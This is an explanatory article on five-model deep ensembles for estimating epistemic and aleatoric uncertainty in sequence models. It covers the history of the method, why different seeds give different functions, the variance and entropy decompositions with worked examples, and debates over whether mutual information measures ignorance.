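# Five-model ensembles for estimating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in deep sequence models

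## Sequence models and two kinds of uncertainty

A deep ensemble is a small group of neural networks, by convention five, that have the same design and task but are trained separately. Their average output is the prediction, and their outputs also give an estimate of how far to trust it. Practitioners interpret the uncertainty in each network's own output as noise in the data, and disagreement between the networks as a sign of something they have not learned. Early work on the method used images and tabular data. People now apply it to sequential data too, including text, speech, physiological signals, DNA and the time series used in forecasting.

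### What a sequence model puts out

A sequence model is a network whose input or output is an ordered series. A language model, for example, takes text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "The capital of Australia is", the model might put 0.80 on "Canberra", 0.15 on "Sydney" and spread the remaining 0.05 over tens of thousands of other tokens. These probabilities come from the network's last step, the softmax function, which turns arbitrary scores into positive numbers that sum to one. To write a whole sentence, a program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Such a model is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each element from the ones before it.

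A time series is a sequence of measurements at evenly spaced times. Suppose a hospital feeds the last sixty days of admissions into a network to predict the next fourteen. A point forecast gives one number for each day. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution for each day, often a bell curve, in which case the network outputs a mean and a variance instead of one number. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, includes hospital planning among the cases where a single number is not enough. The number of beds to keep free depends on how high admissions could rise.

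Variance measures the width of a numerical forecast as the average squared distance from the mean. If tomorrow will bring either 90 or 110 admissions with equal probability, the mean is 100 and the variance is 100. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 10 admissions.

Tokens have no distances between them, so for text one uses entropy instead. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

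H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A certain outcome has zero.

Entropy and variance describe a forecast before the outcome is known, whereas negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores it afterwards. NLL is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. If "Canberra" comes next, the model above scores −ln 0.80 = 0.22. If it had given "Canberra" a probability of only 0.01, it would have scored 4.61. Entropy is the average NLL a forecast would receive if its own probabilities were correct.

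Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 events with a stated probability of 70%, about 70 should happen; if only 55 do, the forecasts are overconfident. A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Forecasters therefore also want sharpness, meaning distributions as narrow as calibration allows.

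### Noise and ignorance

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may well assign probability one half to each answer in both cases, which gives an entropy of 0.693 nats for each question. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary can remove it, whereas the uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because no amount of reading can.

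Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin *alea* for dice, comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, like the uncertainty of a coin toss, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek *episteme* for knowledge, comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it.

Suppose the hospital's network predicts 100 admissions, with a standard deviation of 10, for each of two wards. The emergency ward has ten years of records, and its admissions on winter Mondays have always varied by about that much. Another year of records would not reduce this variation, so it makes sense to accept it and keep spare beds. The children's ward opened only three weeks ago, so it makes sense to keep collecting data and, in the meantime, let someone who has run a similar ward set the staffing.

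The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty may not matter when someone must decide immediately and cannot gather more information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesian statisticians often argue that a single probability is enough for such a decision. The distinction becomes useful when there are other options, such as declining to answer, waiting, or choosing which new examples to collect (active learning).

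The two terms are older than machine learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces them to a dispute about whether a probability is a long-run frequency or a degree of belief, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) credits their popularity in the field to work by Yarin Gal and Alex Kendall in 2016 and 2017. The distinction between them is less firm than the definitions suggest. If the hospital network is given a calendar of school holidays, part of the swing on winter Mondays may become predictable. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even the coin can change category, since somebody who knew its full physical state could call the toss better than chance. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, treat the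 split as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. "Aleatoric" is best read as "irreducible for this kind of model, given these inputs".

More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it is informative about the question being asked. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example with two regions. Every training example comes from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. The question concerns region 1, where the label equals a hidden bit that has no influence on region 0. Uncertainty about the answer is 0.693 nats after either ten or ten million training examples, but one example from region 1 reduces it to zero. The problem can remain even if region 1 is merely rare in the training data. If one record in ten thousand comes from region 1, a sample of a thousand records has about a 90% chance of containing none. Young therefore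 distinguishes the epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data removes from the part that only data from elsewhere can remove. In the hospital example, the network may learn almost nothing about the children's ward from further years of emergency records.

A query from region 1 is an extreme case of an out-of-distribution input, a kind of input that the training data did not contain. A page of Swahili given to a model trained on English news is a similar case.

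Researchers disagree about what high epistemic uncertainty would look like. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, describes a learner who has concluded that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining beliefs, but close to zero if it means the range of models still possible, because only two are left. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes replacing the two-way scheme altogether. Deep ensembles treat epistemic uncertainty as disagreement, and most of the practical literature has followed them.

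### Why one network reports mainly the noise

Training adjusts a network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce its average NLL on the training data. If a thousand training texts share the same opening, and half continue with one word and half with another, a network that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average NLL of 0.693 on that word. A network that gives 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second has an average of 1.20. Training therefore pushes the output towards the frequencies in the data, and the entropy of that output is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

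The output doesn't show how much evidence those frequencies are based on. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can offer 20% as a best guess from little data. From the percentages alone, the 20% forecast looks better informed. The problem is worse for out-of-distribution inputs, because the network was never trained on anything like them. Its output for these inputs may be close to 0.5 or close to 1, depending on what the weights happen to produce.

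*Position* (2026), which argues for a richer representation of uncertainty than a single predictive distribution, repeats the now-standard view that the entropy of a softmax output is a reliable guide only to aleatoric uncertainty. Failures from the late 2010s show what this can look like. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate confident error with EfficientNet, an image classifier from 2019, which labelled one test picture "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and another "stone wall" with 88%. In a text example from 2018, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" in a damning film review flipped a classifier's prediction from negative to positive. The researchers had searched for such a change, so the example shows that the error is possible but provides little evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

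Gillis and Trappenberg write that modern networks are often better calibrated straight after training than the models that prompted much of this research. They add that calibration on familiar data does not automatically carry over to unfamiliar data, where a well-calibrated network can still be confidently wrong. The heading includes the word "mainly" because the entropy of an output often rises on strange inputs. *Position* cites experiments from 2024 in which aleatoric measures detected out-of-distribution inputs better than the epistemic measures designed for the job.

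### From committees to deep ensembles

An ensemble supplies the missing information by comparing the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting points. These outputs should be similar where data are plentiful, but can differ where data are lacking. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating ensembles of classifiers, contrasts the two extremes. For example, five members might each assign a probability of 0.6 to "head" as the meaning of a word, or three might assign it 0.98 and two 0.03. The average is 0.6 in both cases. The first case counts as aleatoric uncertainty because all the members give the same uncertain prediction, while the second counts as epistemic because each member's prediction is nearly certain but the predictions contradict each other.

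The practice of averaging networks began as a way to make fewer errors. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, proposed groups of similar networks to reduce the error that remained after careful tuning of a single one. Four years later Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, supplied the arithmetic. They named the variance of the members' outputs around their average the "ambiguity", and showed that for squared errors

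error of the average = average error of the members − ambiguity

Suppose the true value is 10 and five networks predict 8, 9, 11, 12 and 15. Their squared errors average 7, but their mean prediction, 11, has a squared error of only 1. The difference of 6 is the ambiguity, which measures how much the networks disagree. Averaging helps because they disagree, and computing the ambiguity doesn't require the true value.

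Krogh and Vedelsby used that last fact to choose training data. They trained five small networks to imitate a square wave, starting from one example and repeatedly adding whichever of 800 random inputs the networks disagreed on most. This ensemble learned the wave better than one trained on randomly chosen examples. Because a squared error cannot be negative, the members' average error is always at least as large as the ambiguity, so strong disagreement guarantees that the members are wrong on average. Krogh and Vedelsby also recognized that weak disagreement does not guarantee accuracy, since all five networks can share a mistake.

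Statisticians meanwhile developed the same idea for decision trees, which classify by a chain of simple questions. In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) trained each tree on a bootstrap sample, drawn at random from the training set with repeats allowed until it was as large as the original. Voting among 50 such trees cut classification errors by 6% to 77%, depending on the data set. Bagging works for methods that change a lot when their training data change a little, and Breiman counted neural networks among them. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) added a random choice of input variables at every question in the tree. He also bounded the forest's error in terms of how strong the individual trees are and how closely their errors correlate.

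Researchers who wanted uncertainty from a neural network, and not just accuracy, mostly took another road. A Bayesian neural network, an idea of the early 1990s, replaces the single trained set of weights with a probability distribution over all possible sets. It starts from a prior distribution over the weights w, updates it on the training data D to get a posterior, and predicts by averaging over every setting in proportion to its posterior probability:

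p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Epistemic uncertainty widens the prediction when weight settings that fit the data equally well give different predictions for a new input x. This integral can be computed exactly only for the smallest networks. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, typically one bell curve per weight, which doubles the number of parameters to learn. Markov chain Monte Carlo samples from the posterior itself but is slow. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the common variational methods also concentrate around one good solution and miss others that fit equally well, so they underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

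Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced in 2016, is an approximation that takes less compute because it needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step so that they don't rely too heavily on one another. Gal and Ghahramani left it on at prediction time and ran the same input through the network many times, with different units off each time. The mean of the resulting predictions is the forecast, and their spread estimates the uncertainty. But the thinned copies of the network share weights and so resemble each other closely, and the spread depends on the dropout rate, which the user has to choose.

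Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016, usually cited as 2017) observed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that dropout can equally well be read as an average over many networks with shared weights. They proposed averaging networks that share no weights instead. Their method trains a handful of ordinary networks from separate random starts, each of which outputs a full probability distribution, and they recommended five networks as the default. On their benchmarks, the ensemble matched or beat Monte Carlo dropout and gave higher uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs, with little change to normal training code. They believed they were the first to study ensembles of networks for this purpose and to compare them with approximate Bayesian methods. The comparison was the newer part, since Krogh and Vedelsby had used disagreement between networks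 to gauge epistemic uncertainty two decades earlier.

Deep ensembles have since become what Gillis and Trappenberg call the de facto gold standard, although their lead over other methods shrinks once the members are properly calibrated. The original argument for them, that they are simple, still persuades people who work with sequences. *Forecasting the Number of Harvest-ready Fruits of Sweet Peppers* (2026) describes a model that predicts greenhouse harvests from time-series data. To tell growers how far to trust each count, its designers trained several copies of the model from different random seeds, which fix each copy's starting weights and data order. They chose this approach because a full Bayesian treatment of a sequence model would have required too much computation.

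## How the five models are trained and why they differ

Training a deep ensemble means running an ordinary training program five times with different random numbers. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described the procedure in short pseudocode in 2017, and practitioners still follow most of it. All five networks have the same design and learn from the same data, so any differences between their predictions come from the random numbers.

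### The 2017 recipe

The loss that training reduces should be a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that a forecaster can optimize on average only by reporting the true probabilities. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70% and a forecaster reports r. Under negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average penalty is −0.7 ln r − 0.3 ln(1 − r), which is lowest at r = 0.7. If the penalty were the distance between r and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for a dry day), it would average 0.7 − 0.4r, which is lowest at r = 1, so the forecaster would do best by reporting that rain is certain. Classifiers and language models already train on NLL, usually called cross-entropy, so their loss needs no change.

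Networks that predict numbers do need one. They usually output a single value and train on the mean squared error, which contains no statement of uncertainty. The recipe gives each network two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², and treats the observed value y as a draw from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with that mean and variance. The loss is then

−ln p(y | x) = ½ ln σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + constant

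The fraction penalizes errors that are large relative to the predicted variance, and the logarithm penalizes a large variance. If a forecast misses by 10 admissions, the loss without the constant is 3.61 for a predicted standard deviation of 5, 2.80 for 10 and 3.12 for 20. Training therefore pushes the variance towards the typical squared error. To keep the variance positive, the network passes its raw output z through the softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ), and adds a small minimum such as 0.000001.

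Each network starts from its own random weights and trains on the full training set in its own random order. The networks never exchange information, so five machines can train them at the same time.

An optional step adds adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly in the direction that most increases the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input, and the recommended ε is 1% of each input's range. The network trains on both x and x′ with the same target, which should make its predictions change smoothly around the training points. In the original experiments, adversarial training helped on handwritten digits at every ensemble size. On photographs of house numbers it helped a single network slightly and larger ensembles less, and on the regression benchmarks it made no significant difference. One conference reviewer of the paper by Lakshminarayanan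 and colleagues called adversarial training the paper's weakest part. The method also doesn't apply directly to text, because one cannot change a token by 1%.

At prediction time, all members count equally:

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(y | x)

For tokens or classes, the ensemble averages the five models' lists of probabilities. For numerical forecasts, averaging gives a mixture of five bell curves, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replaced with a single bell curve of the same mean and variance to make intervals easier to compute.

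The default of M = 5 comes from the same pseudocode, and there is no theoretical reason to use exactly five. In the original experiments, five networks were enough to clearly improve the uncertainty estimates. Gillis and Trappenberg report that five was still a common choice in 2026, with diminishing returns from adding more.

### Trouble with variance outputs

Each network has a variance output because the spread of the five networks' predictions misses the noise in the data. Networks trained on the same data tend to agree about the average even where individual outcomes vary a lot. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks on squared error, without a variance output, to predict a song's year of release. When they used the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty, the intervals that should have held 80% of the true values held only 20%. With a variance output, the intervals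 were well calibrated.

The variance output can make the predicted mean less accurate, however. On six of ten regression benchmarks, five networks with variance outputs had a higher root-mean-square error than five trained on squared error, although most of the differences were small. The largest proportional increase, from 1.61 to 2.09, was on a data set on building energy use. On two data sets the variance output reduced the error, in one case from 2.78 to 1.58.

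The researchers attribute the losses to training on NLL instead of squared error. This can happen because the gradient of the NLL with respect to μ is (μ − y)/σ², so doubling the predicted standard deviation cuts the gradient from the same error to a quarter. A network can therefore lower its loss on difficult examples by predicting a high variance for them, and then learn little more from them.

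A flexible network can also predict almost no noise because it has memorized the training data. If it fits a training value exactly, the remaining loss is ½ ln σ², which falls without limit as σ approaches zero. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues acknowledged that their loss might overfit and suggested placing a prior on the weights. They also suggested heavier-tailed distributions for data that a bell curve describes badly.

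Multi-step forecasts raise another difficulty. A referee of the paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted that the loss would extend easily to several outputs that depend on each other. For example, if a network predicts a separate variance for each of the next fourteen days of hospital admissions, its forecast doesn't capture that one bad day makes the next more likely to be bad too.

### Why every member sees all the data

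Breiman's bagging, which trains each network on a separate bootstrap sample, would seem the natural way to make five networks differ. With N training examples, each example has a probability of 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N of appearing in a given sample. This approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, for large N, so each network would train without about 37% of the examples.

Losing this data hurts decision trees less than neural networks, which usually need a lot of data. Some simpler models, such as logistic regression, have a training loss with a single minimum, so they reach the same weights wherever they start, and only a change in the data can make two copies differ. A neural network's training loss has many minima, and the starting weights influence which one it reaches.

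*Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) compared the two sources of variety on image classifiers. The members of one ensemble had different starting weights and the same data, while those of the other had the same starting weights and different bootstrap samples. Both ensembles beat a single network, but the bootstrapped one was less accurate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also found that bootstrapping made their results worse. Each bootstrap sample omits some of the training data, and according to *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024), this loss can make the ensemble worse than one network trained on all the data.

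### Why different seeds give different functions

Five models trained on the same data from different starting weights could still learn nearly the same function. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) tested this in *Deep Ensembles* with image classifiers, mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

They first compared weights and found that networks trained from different seeds had weight vectors at almost right angles to each other, so the weights were essentially unrelated. This alone doesn't show that the networks compute different functions, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. They therefore also counted how often two networks gave the same image different labels. Snapshots from the later stages of one training run mostly agreed, while the end points of separate runs disagreed much more often,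 even though they were about equally accurate.

In the usual explanation, the loss is a landscape where each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Training moves downhill from a random starting position and stops in one of many valleys. The functions found in different valleys all fit the training data well, but they differ on new inputs where the training data don't determine the output. Methods such as Monte Carlo dropout stay near one solution, so they produce variations on a single function.

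Fort and colleagues measured the difference by showing photographs of house numbers to classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has no class for house numbers. They quantified disagreement between predictions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when all predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.384 for five separately trained networks, 0.153 for five snapshots from one training run, and 0.034 for five networks drawn from a simple bell curve around one solution.

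The straight line between two solutions crosses a region of high loss, but researchers had found curved paths between solutions along which the loss stays low. Fort and colleagues later followed such a path and saw that accuracy stayed almost constant while the predictions changed, so the solutions are different functions even though they are connected.

When Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the data order separately, the starting weights caused more of the disagreement, though the data order mattered more when the training steps were large. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports a similar result for small language models that predict text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. Changing the data order as well as the starting weights increased their disagreement by only about 4% on average. Members that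 begin from a shared, partly trained model lose much of this variety, which limits some of the less compute-intensive alternatives to full ensembles.

Some researchers interpret the five solutions as samples from different peaks of a Bayesian posterior, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the samples are representative. Gillis and Trappenberg describe anchored ensembling, a modification from 2020 that brings the ensemble closer to Bayesian inference. It draws a random set of weights from the prior for each member and penalizes the member for moving away from those weights.

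### How much of the uncertainty the seeds capture

A different seed would have produced a different network, but so would a different set of training examples from the same source. Both belong to epistemic uncertainty, and a deep ensemble varies only the seed. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, expressed the consequence as a formula for the average of M networks:

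variance of the average = data variance + (seed variance) / M

If a prediction has a data variance of 4 and a seed variance of 20, a single network has a total variance of 24, and the average of five networks has a variance of 4 + 20/5 = 8. The members' disagreement estimates the seed variance but contains no information about the data variance. Huang and colleagues later replaced this draft because some of its assumptions were too restrictive, but the formula holds whenever the training runs are independent given the data.

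How serious the omission is depends on the relative size of the two variances. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) measured this for classifiers using mutual information, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. This difference is zero when all the networks agree.

For CIFAR-10 they made 25 resampled versions of the training set and trained 25 networks with different seeds on each, plus 25 on the original data, for a total of 650. Their resampling gave every example a random weight instead of leaving some out. The mutual information across all the networks trained on resampled data then splits exactly into two parts:

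data part = H(average of all networks) − mean of H(average for one training set)

seed part = mean of H(average for one training set) − mean of H(single network)

An ordinary deep ensemble computes the same quantity as the seed part, but on the original training set. Jain and Bates also proved that, as the amount of data grows, the sum of the two parts approaches the mutual information that a full Bayesian calculation would give. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights describes the data perfectly and that the data determine it uniquely. They concede that these assumptions are doubtful for deep networks, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

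On CIFAR-10 the seed part was much the larger. The slope of a line fitted through all the test images put the data part at 0.11 times the seed part. The deep ensemble's own estimate was 0.98 times the seed part, and the two ranked the images in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. One would expect the choice of examples to matter more when there are fewer of them, so Jain and Bates repeated the experiment on smaller portions of the data:

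| Share of CIFAR-10 training data | Data part relative to seed part (slope) | Deep ensemble relative to seed part (slope) | Rank correlation of deep ensemble with seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.21 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| 25% | 0.22 | 1.26 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Even with 2,500 images, the data part stayed at about a fifth of the seed part. The lower correlation means that a deep ensemble trained on little data identifies the most uncertain inputs less reliably.

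Their one experiment on sequences used AG News, a set of 120,000 news articles in four categories. They took TinyBERT, a small pretrained language model with 14.5 million weights, added a randomly initialized output layer and trained 25 copies to classify the articles. The data part was 0.37 times the seed part, or 0.47 times with ordinary bootstrap samples. Seeds accounted for roughly 70% of the measured uncertainty, even though the copies shared all their pretrained weights. The deep ensemble's estimate was 0.88 times the seed part, and the two had a correlation of 0.97. Because the models assigned one label to each article, the experiment does not directly test models that write text token by token.

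The weakest case was a set of 900 photographs of skin lesions, where the data part was 0.66 times the seed part. Only a small network on top of fixed, pretrained features was trained from random weights, which may have reduced the variation between seeds.

Jain and Bates suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more effectively than additional data. This advice is more useful to someone with a single network than to someone who already has five. When disagreements are small, mutual information behaves much like a variance, so averaging five members should leave about a fifth of the seed part. For the news articles, the remaining seed part is 0.2, compared with a data part of 0.37, which adding members would not reduce.

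### Forcing the members to disagree

If disagreement is what makes averaging work, it seems sensible to ask for more of it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues themselves suggested that making the members' predictions less correlated might improve the ensemble further. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity for squared errors has a counterpart for NLL:

loss of the pooled prediction = average loss of the members − diversity

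Training can reward the diversity term directly, but this may also raise the members' average loss. The ensemble improves only if diversity rises by more than the average loss does.

*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2023) tested rewards for predictive diversity on nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers. The rewards improved ensembles of very small networks but worsened ensembles of larger ones, such as ResNet 18. Penalizing diversity did not harm these larger ensembles and sometimes improved them.

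Rewarding diversity can hurt an ensemble of strong networks because they are already confident and correct on most inputs, where a member can only disagree by giving the correct answer a lower probability. Suppose five members all give the correct answer a probability of 0.98, for a loss of 0.02. If a diversity reward pushes one of them down to 0.5, diversity rises from 0 to 0.03, but the members' average loss rises by 0.13 and the loss of the pooled prediction rises from 0.02 to 0.12.

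Combining different network designs doesn't weaken the individual members, because each can still be as good as its design allows. Abe and colleagues formed over 1,000 ensembles from 304 trained networks and found that mixing designs helped slightly, but using stronger networks helped far more, even though stronger networks disagree less.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues obtained a similar result with language models. They trained byte-level models of four sizes, from 2.8 to 51 million weights, and copied each about five-eighths of the way through training. The original continued as usual, while the copy trained to lower the loss of the pair's pooled prediction, which rewards it for differing from the original. These pairs were 2.3 to 2.7 times as diverse as ordinary pairs copied at the same point. But their members became worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the gain from the added diversity.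 The pooled loss changed by less than a thousandth of a bit per byte, and sometimes it rose.

Those figures are for a pool that averages log probabilities. With the usual average of probabilities, the pooled loss rose at all four sizes.

Models trained from separate seeds did better without any reward. At the smallest size, two of them had about one and a half times the diversity of the rewarded pair, and each was as good as a normally trained model. The experiment had only one run per size and didn't apply the reward to models with separate seeds, so it doesn't rule out some benefit for them. But the image experiments, in which members trained together under such a reward, give little reason to expect a benefit.

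Another approach is to give the members different assumptions instead of rewarding disagreement. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) argues that variation between seeds mainly reflects the randomness of training, rather than the more important possibility that future data will differ from past data. In its method, each member learns from a fixed share of every batch, made up of the examples on which it currently does worst. With five members and the default setting, the shares are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%. The smaller shares simulate future data in which hard examples are more common.

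They trained 20 members on CIFAR-10 and tested how well the uncertainty separated familiar images from photographs of places. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Their method scored 92.7%, compared with 90.0% for an ordinary deep ensemble. More than half of that gain came from measuring disagreement differently, based on the range of the members' probabilities. This change alone raised the ordinary ensemble's score to 91.6%.

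Accuracy on familiar images also rose, from 95.7% to 96.4%, so this kind of diversity did not harm the members. The advantage over ordinary ensembles remained when Wang and colleagues mislabelled 10% or 20% of the training images. They tested only on images, though. In text, many of the tokens with the highest loss are ones no model could have predicted, so a language model that concentrated on them might mostly be fitting noise.

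## Splitting one prediction's uncertainty into two parts

Two formulas, one for numerical forecasts and one for probabilities, use the five networks' outputs to split the total uncertainty into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. Both formulas are exact identities, but researchers disagree about whether the two parts really measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

### Numerical forecasts

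Suppose five networks forecast tomorrow's admissions to a small ward. Their means are 10, 12, 11, 9 and 13, and their variances are 4, 5, 4, 3 and 4. Drawing from the pooled forecast means choosing one network at random, then drawing a number from its bell curve. The result varies partly because the networks have different means and partly because each bell curve has some spread.

To separate these effects, write μₘ and σₘ² for the mean and variance of member m, and μ̄ for the average of the means. The average of y² over draws from member m is σₘ² + μₘ². Averaging this over the members and subtracting μ̄² gives the variance of the pooled prediction:

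total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ μₘ² − μ̄²

The last two terms together equal the average squared distance of the members' means from μ̄, so

total variance = mean of the variances + variance of the means

The aleatoric estimate is the mean of the five models' variances, and the epistemic estimate is the variance of their means. In the example, the variances average 4. The means average 11, and their squared distances from 11 are 1, 1, 0, 4 and 4, which average 2. The total variance is therefore 6, a third of which comes from disagreement between the models. Standard deviations don't add in this way, since the two parts have standard deviations of 2 and 1.41 admissions but the total has a standard deviation of 2.45.

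The same calculation works for any method that produces several predictions for one input. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of pulse signals from optical sensors, applies it to Monte Carlo dropout, where repeated runs of one network replace the five members. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) made early use of the split to choose training examples and to weight two risks separately in a controller: the risk from noise and the risk that the controller's model is wrong.

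### Tokens and classes

For probabilities, entropy takes the place of variance. If pₘ is member m's list of probabilities and p̄ is the average list, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty and the members' average entropy is the aleatoric estimate. Mutual information, the difference between them, is the disagreement. It cannot be negative, because averaging different distributions gives a flatter one. One can also compute it directly:

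mutual information = (1/M) Σ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average extra NLL from reporting q when the true probabilities are p. Mutual information is therefore the average extra NLL from using the pooled prediction if the true probabilities are those of a randomly chosen member.

If all five members give each of two classes a probability of 0.5, each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The average prediction is also 50/50 and has the same entropy, so the disagreement is zero.

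Now suppose three members give the first class a probability of 0.9 and two give it 0.1. The pooled probability is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1)/5 = 0.58, which has an entropy of 0.680. Every member has an entropy of 0.325, because 90/10 and 10/90 are equally uncertain. The disagreement is 0.680 − 0.325 = 0.355. The KL formula gives the same result. The divergence from the pool is 0.252 for each of the three majority members and 0.510 for each of the other two, which averages 0.355 over the five.

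| Probabilities for the first class | Total | Aleatoric | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 from all five | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 from three, 0.1 from two | 0.680 | 0.325 | 0.355 |

The totals are almost equal, so the entropy of the pooled prediction alone would hardly distinguish the two cases.

### When variance and entropy part ways

The variance formula also applies to two classes if they are coded as 1 and 0. In the second case, the total variance is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244, of which 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.090 is aleatoric and 0.154 is epistemic. Disagreement makes up 63% of the total variance but only 52% of the total entropy, so a statement such as "half the uncertainty is epistemic" is meaningful only if it names the measure.

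The gap is much wider for rare outcomes. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, derived an approximation that links the two measures when the members don't differ too much:

mutual information ≈ ½ Σ (variance of pₖ across members) / (mean of pₖ)

The sum runs over the classes k. Dividing by the mean gives the same spread more weight when the class is unlikely. Suppose five members give one token probabilities of 0.51, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.49, and another token 0.021, 0.021, 0.011, 0.001 and 0.001. The variance is 0.00008 for both. If each token is treated as a two-way question (this token or any other), the mutual information is 0.00016 nats for the common token and 0.0045 for the rare one, about 28 times as much. Variance can never exceed p̄(1 − p̄), so it must be small when p̄ is near zero. Ensemble members can therefore differ by a factor of twenty on the probability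 of a rare but dangerous event and still have a tiny variance.

Mutual information and epistemic variance, the variance of the members' means, also differ for numerical forecasts. If the five bell curves are too far apart to overlap, their mutual information is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, whether their means are 100 or 1,000 admissions apart, but the epistemic variance keeps growing with the distance. Five members with the same mean but variances of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 have an epistemic variance of zero, but their mutual information is positive because their noise estimates differ. Forecasters still mostly use variance because a mixture of bell curves has no simple formula for its entropy.

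### Objections to the entropy split

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, checked entropy and mutual information against properties that a measure of uncertainty should arguably have. One is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest for a learner who knows nothing. A standard way to represent complete ignorance about a yes-or-no question is to treat every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The split labels 72% of the uncertainty in this state aleatoric and 28% epistemic. Five members with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 come close to this state, with 0.513 nats of average entropy and 0.180 of disagreement.

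Mutual information reaches its maximum when half the learner's belief is on a probability of 0 and half on a probability of 1, even though this belief rules out any chance in the outcome. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. This matters for ensembles because networks that have learned nothing can still agree. Freshly initialized networks often give nearly equal probabilities to all classes. On a two-class problem, five such networks would have close to 0.693 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and almost no disagreement, just like five well-trained networks predicting a coin toss.

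A defender of mutual information can answer that it measures how much learning the true probabilities would reduce the entropy of the next outcome on average. If all probabilities really are equally plausible, the entropy would fall from 0.693 to an average of 0.5 nats, a reduction of 0.193. Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics and object only to the name. The dispute on this point is whether "epistemic uncertainty" should mean the expected benefit of learning the true probabilities or the extent of what the learner doesn't know.

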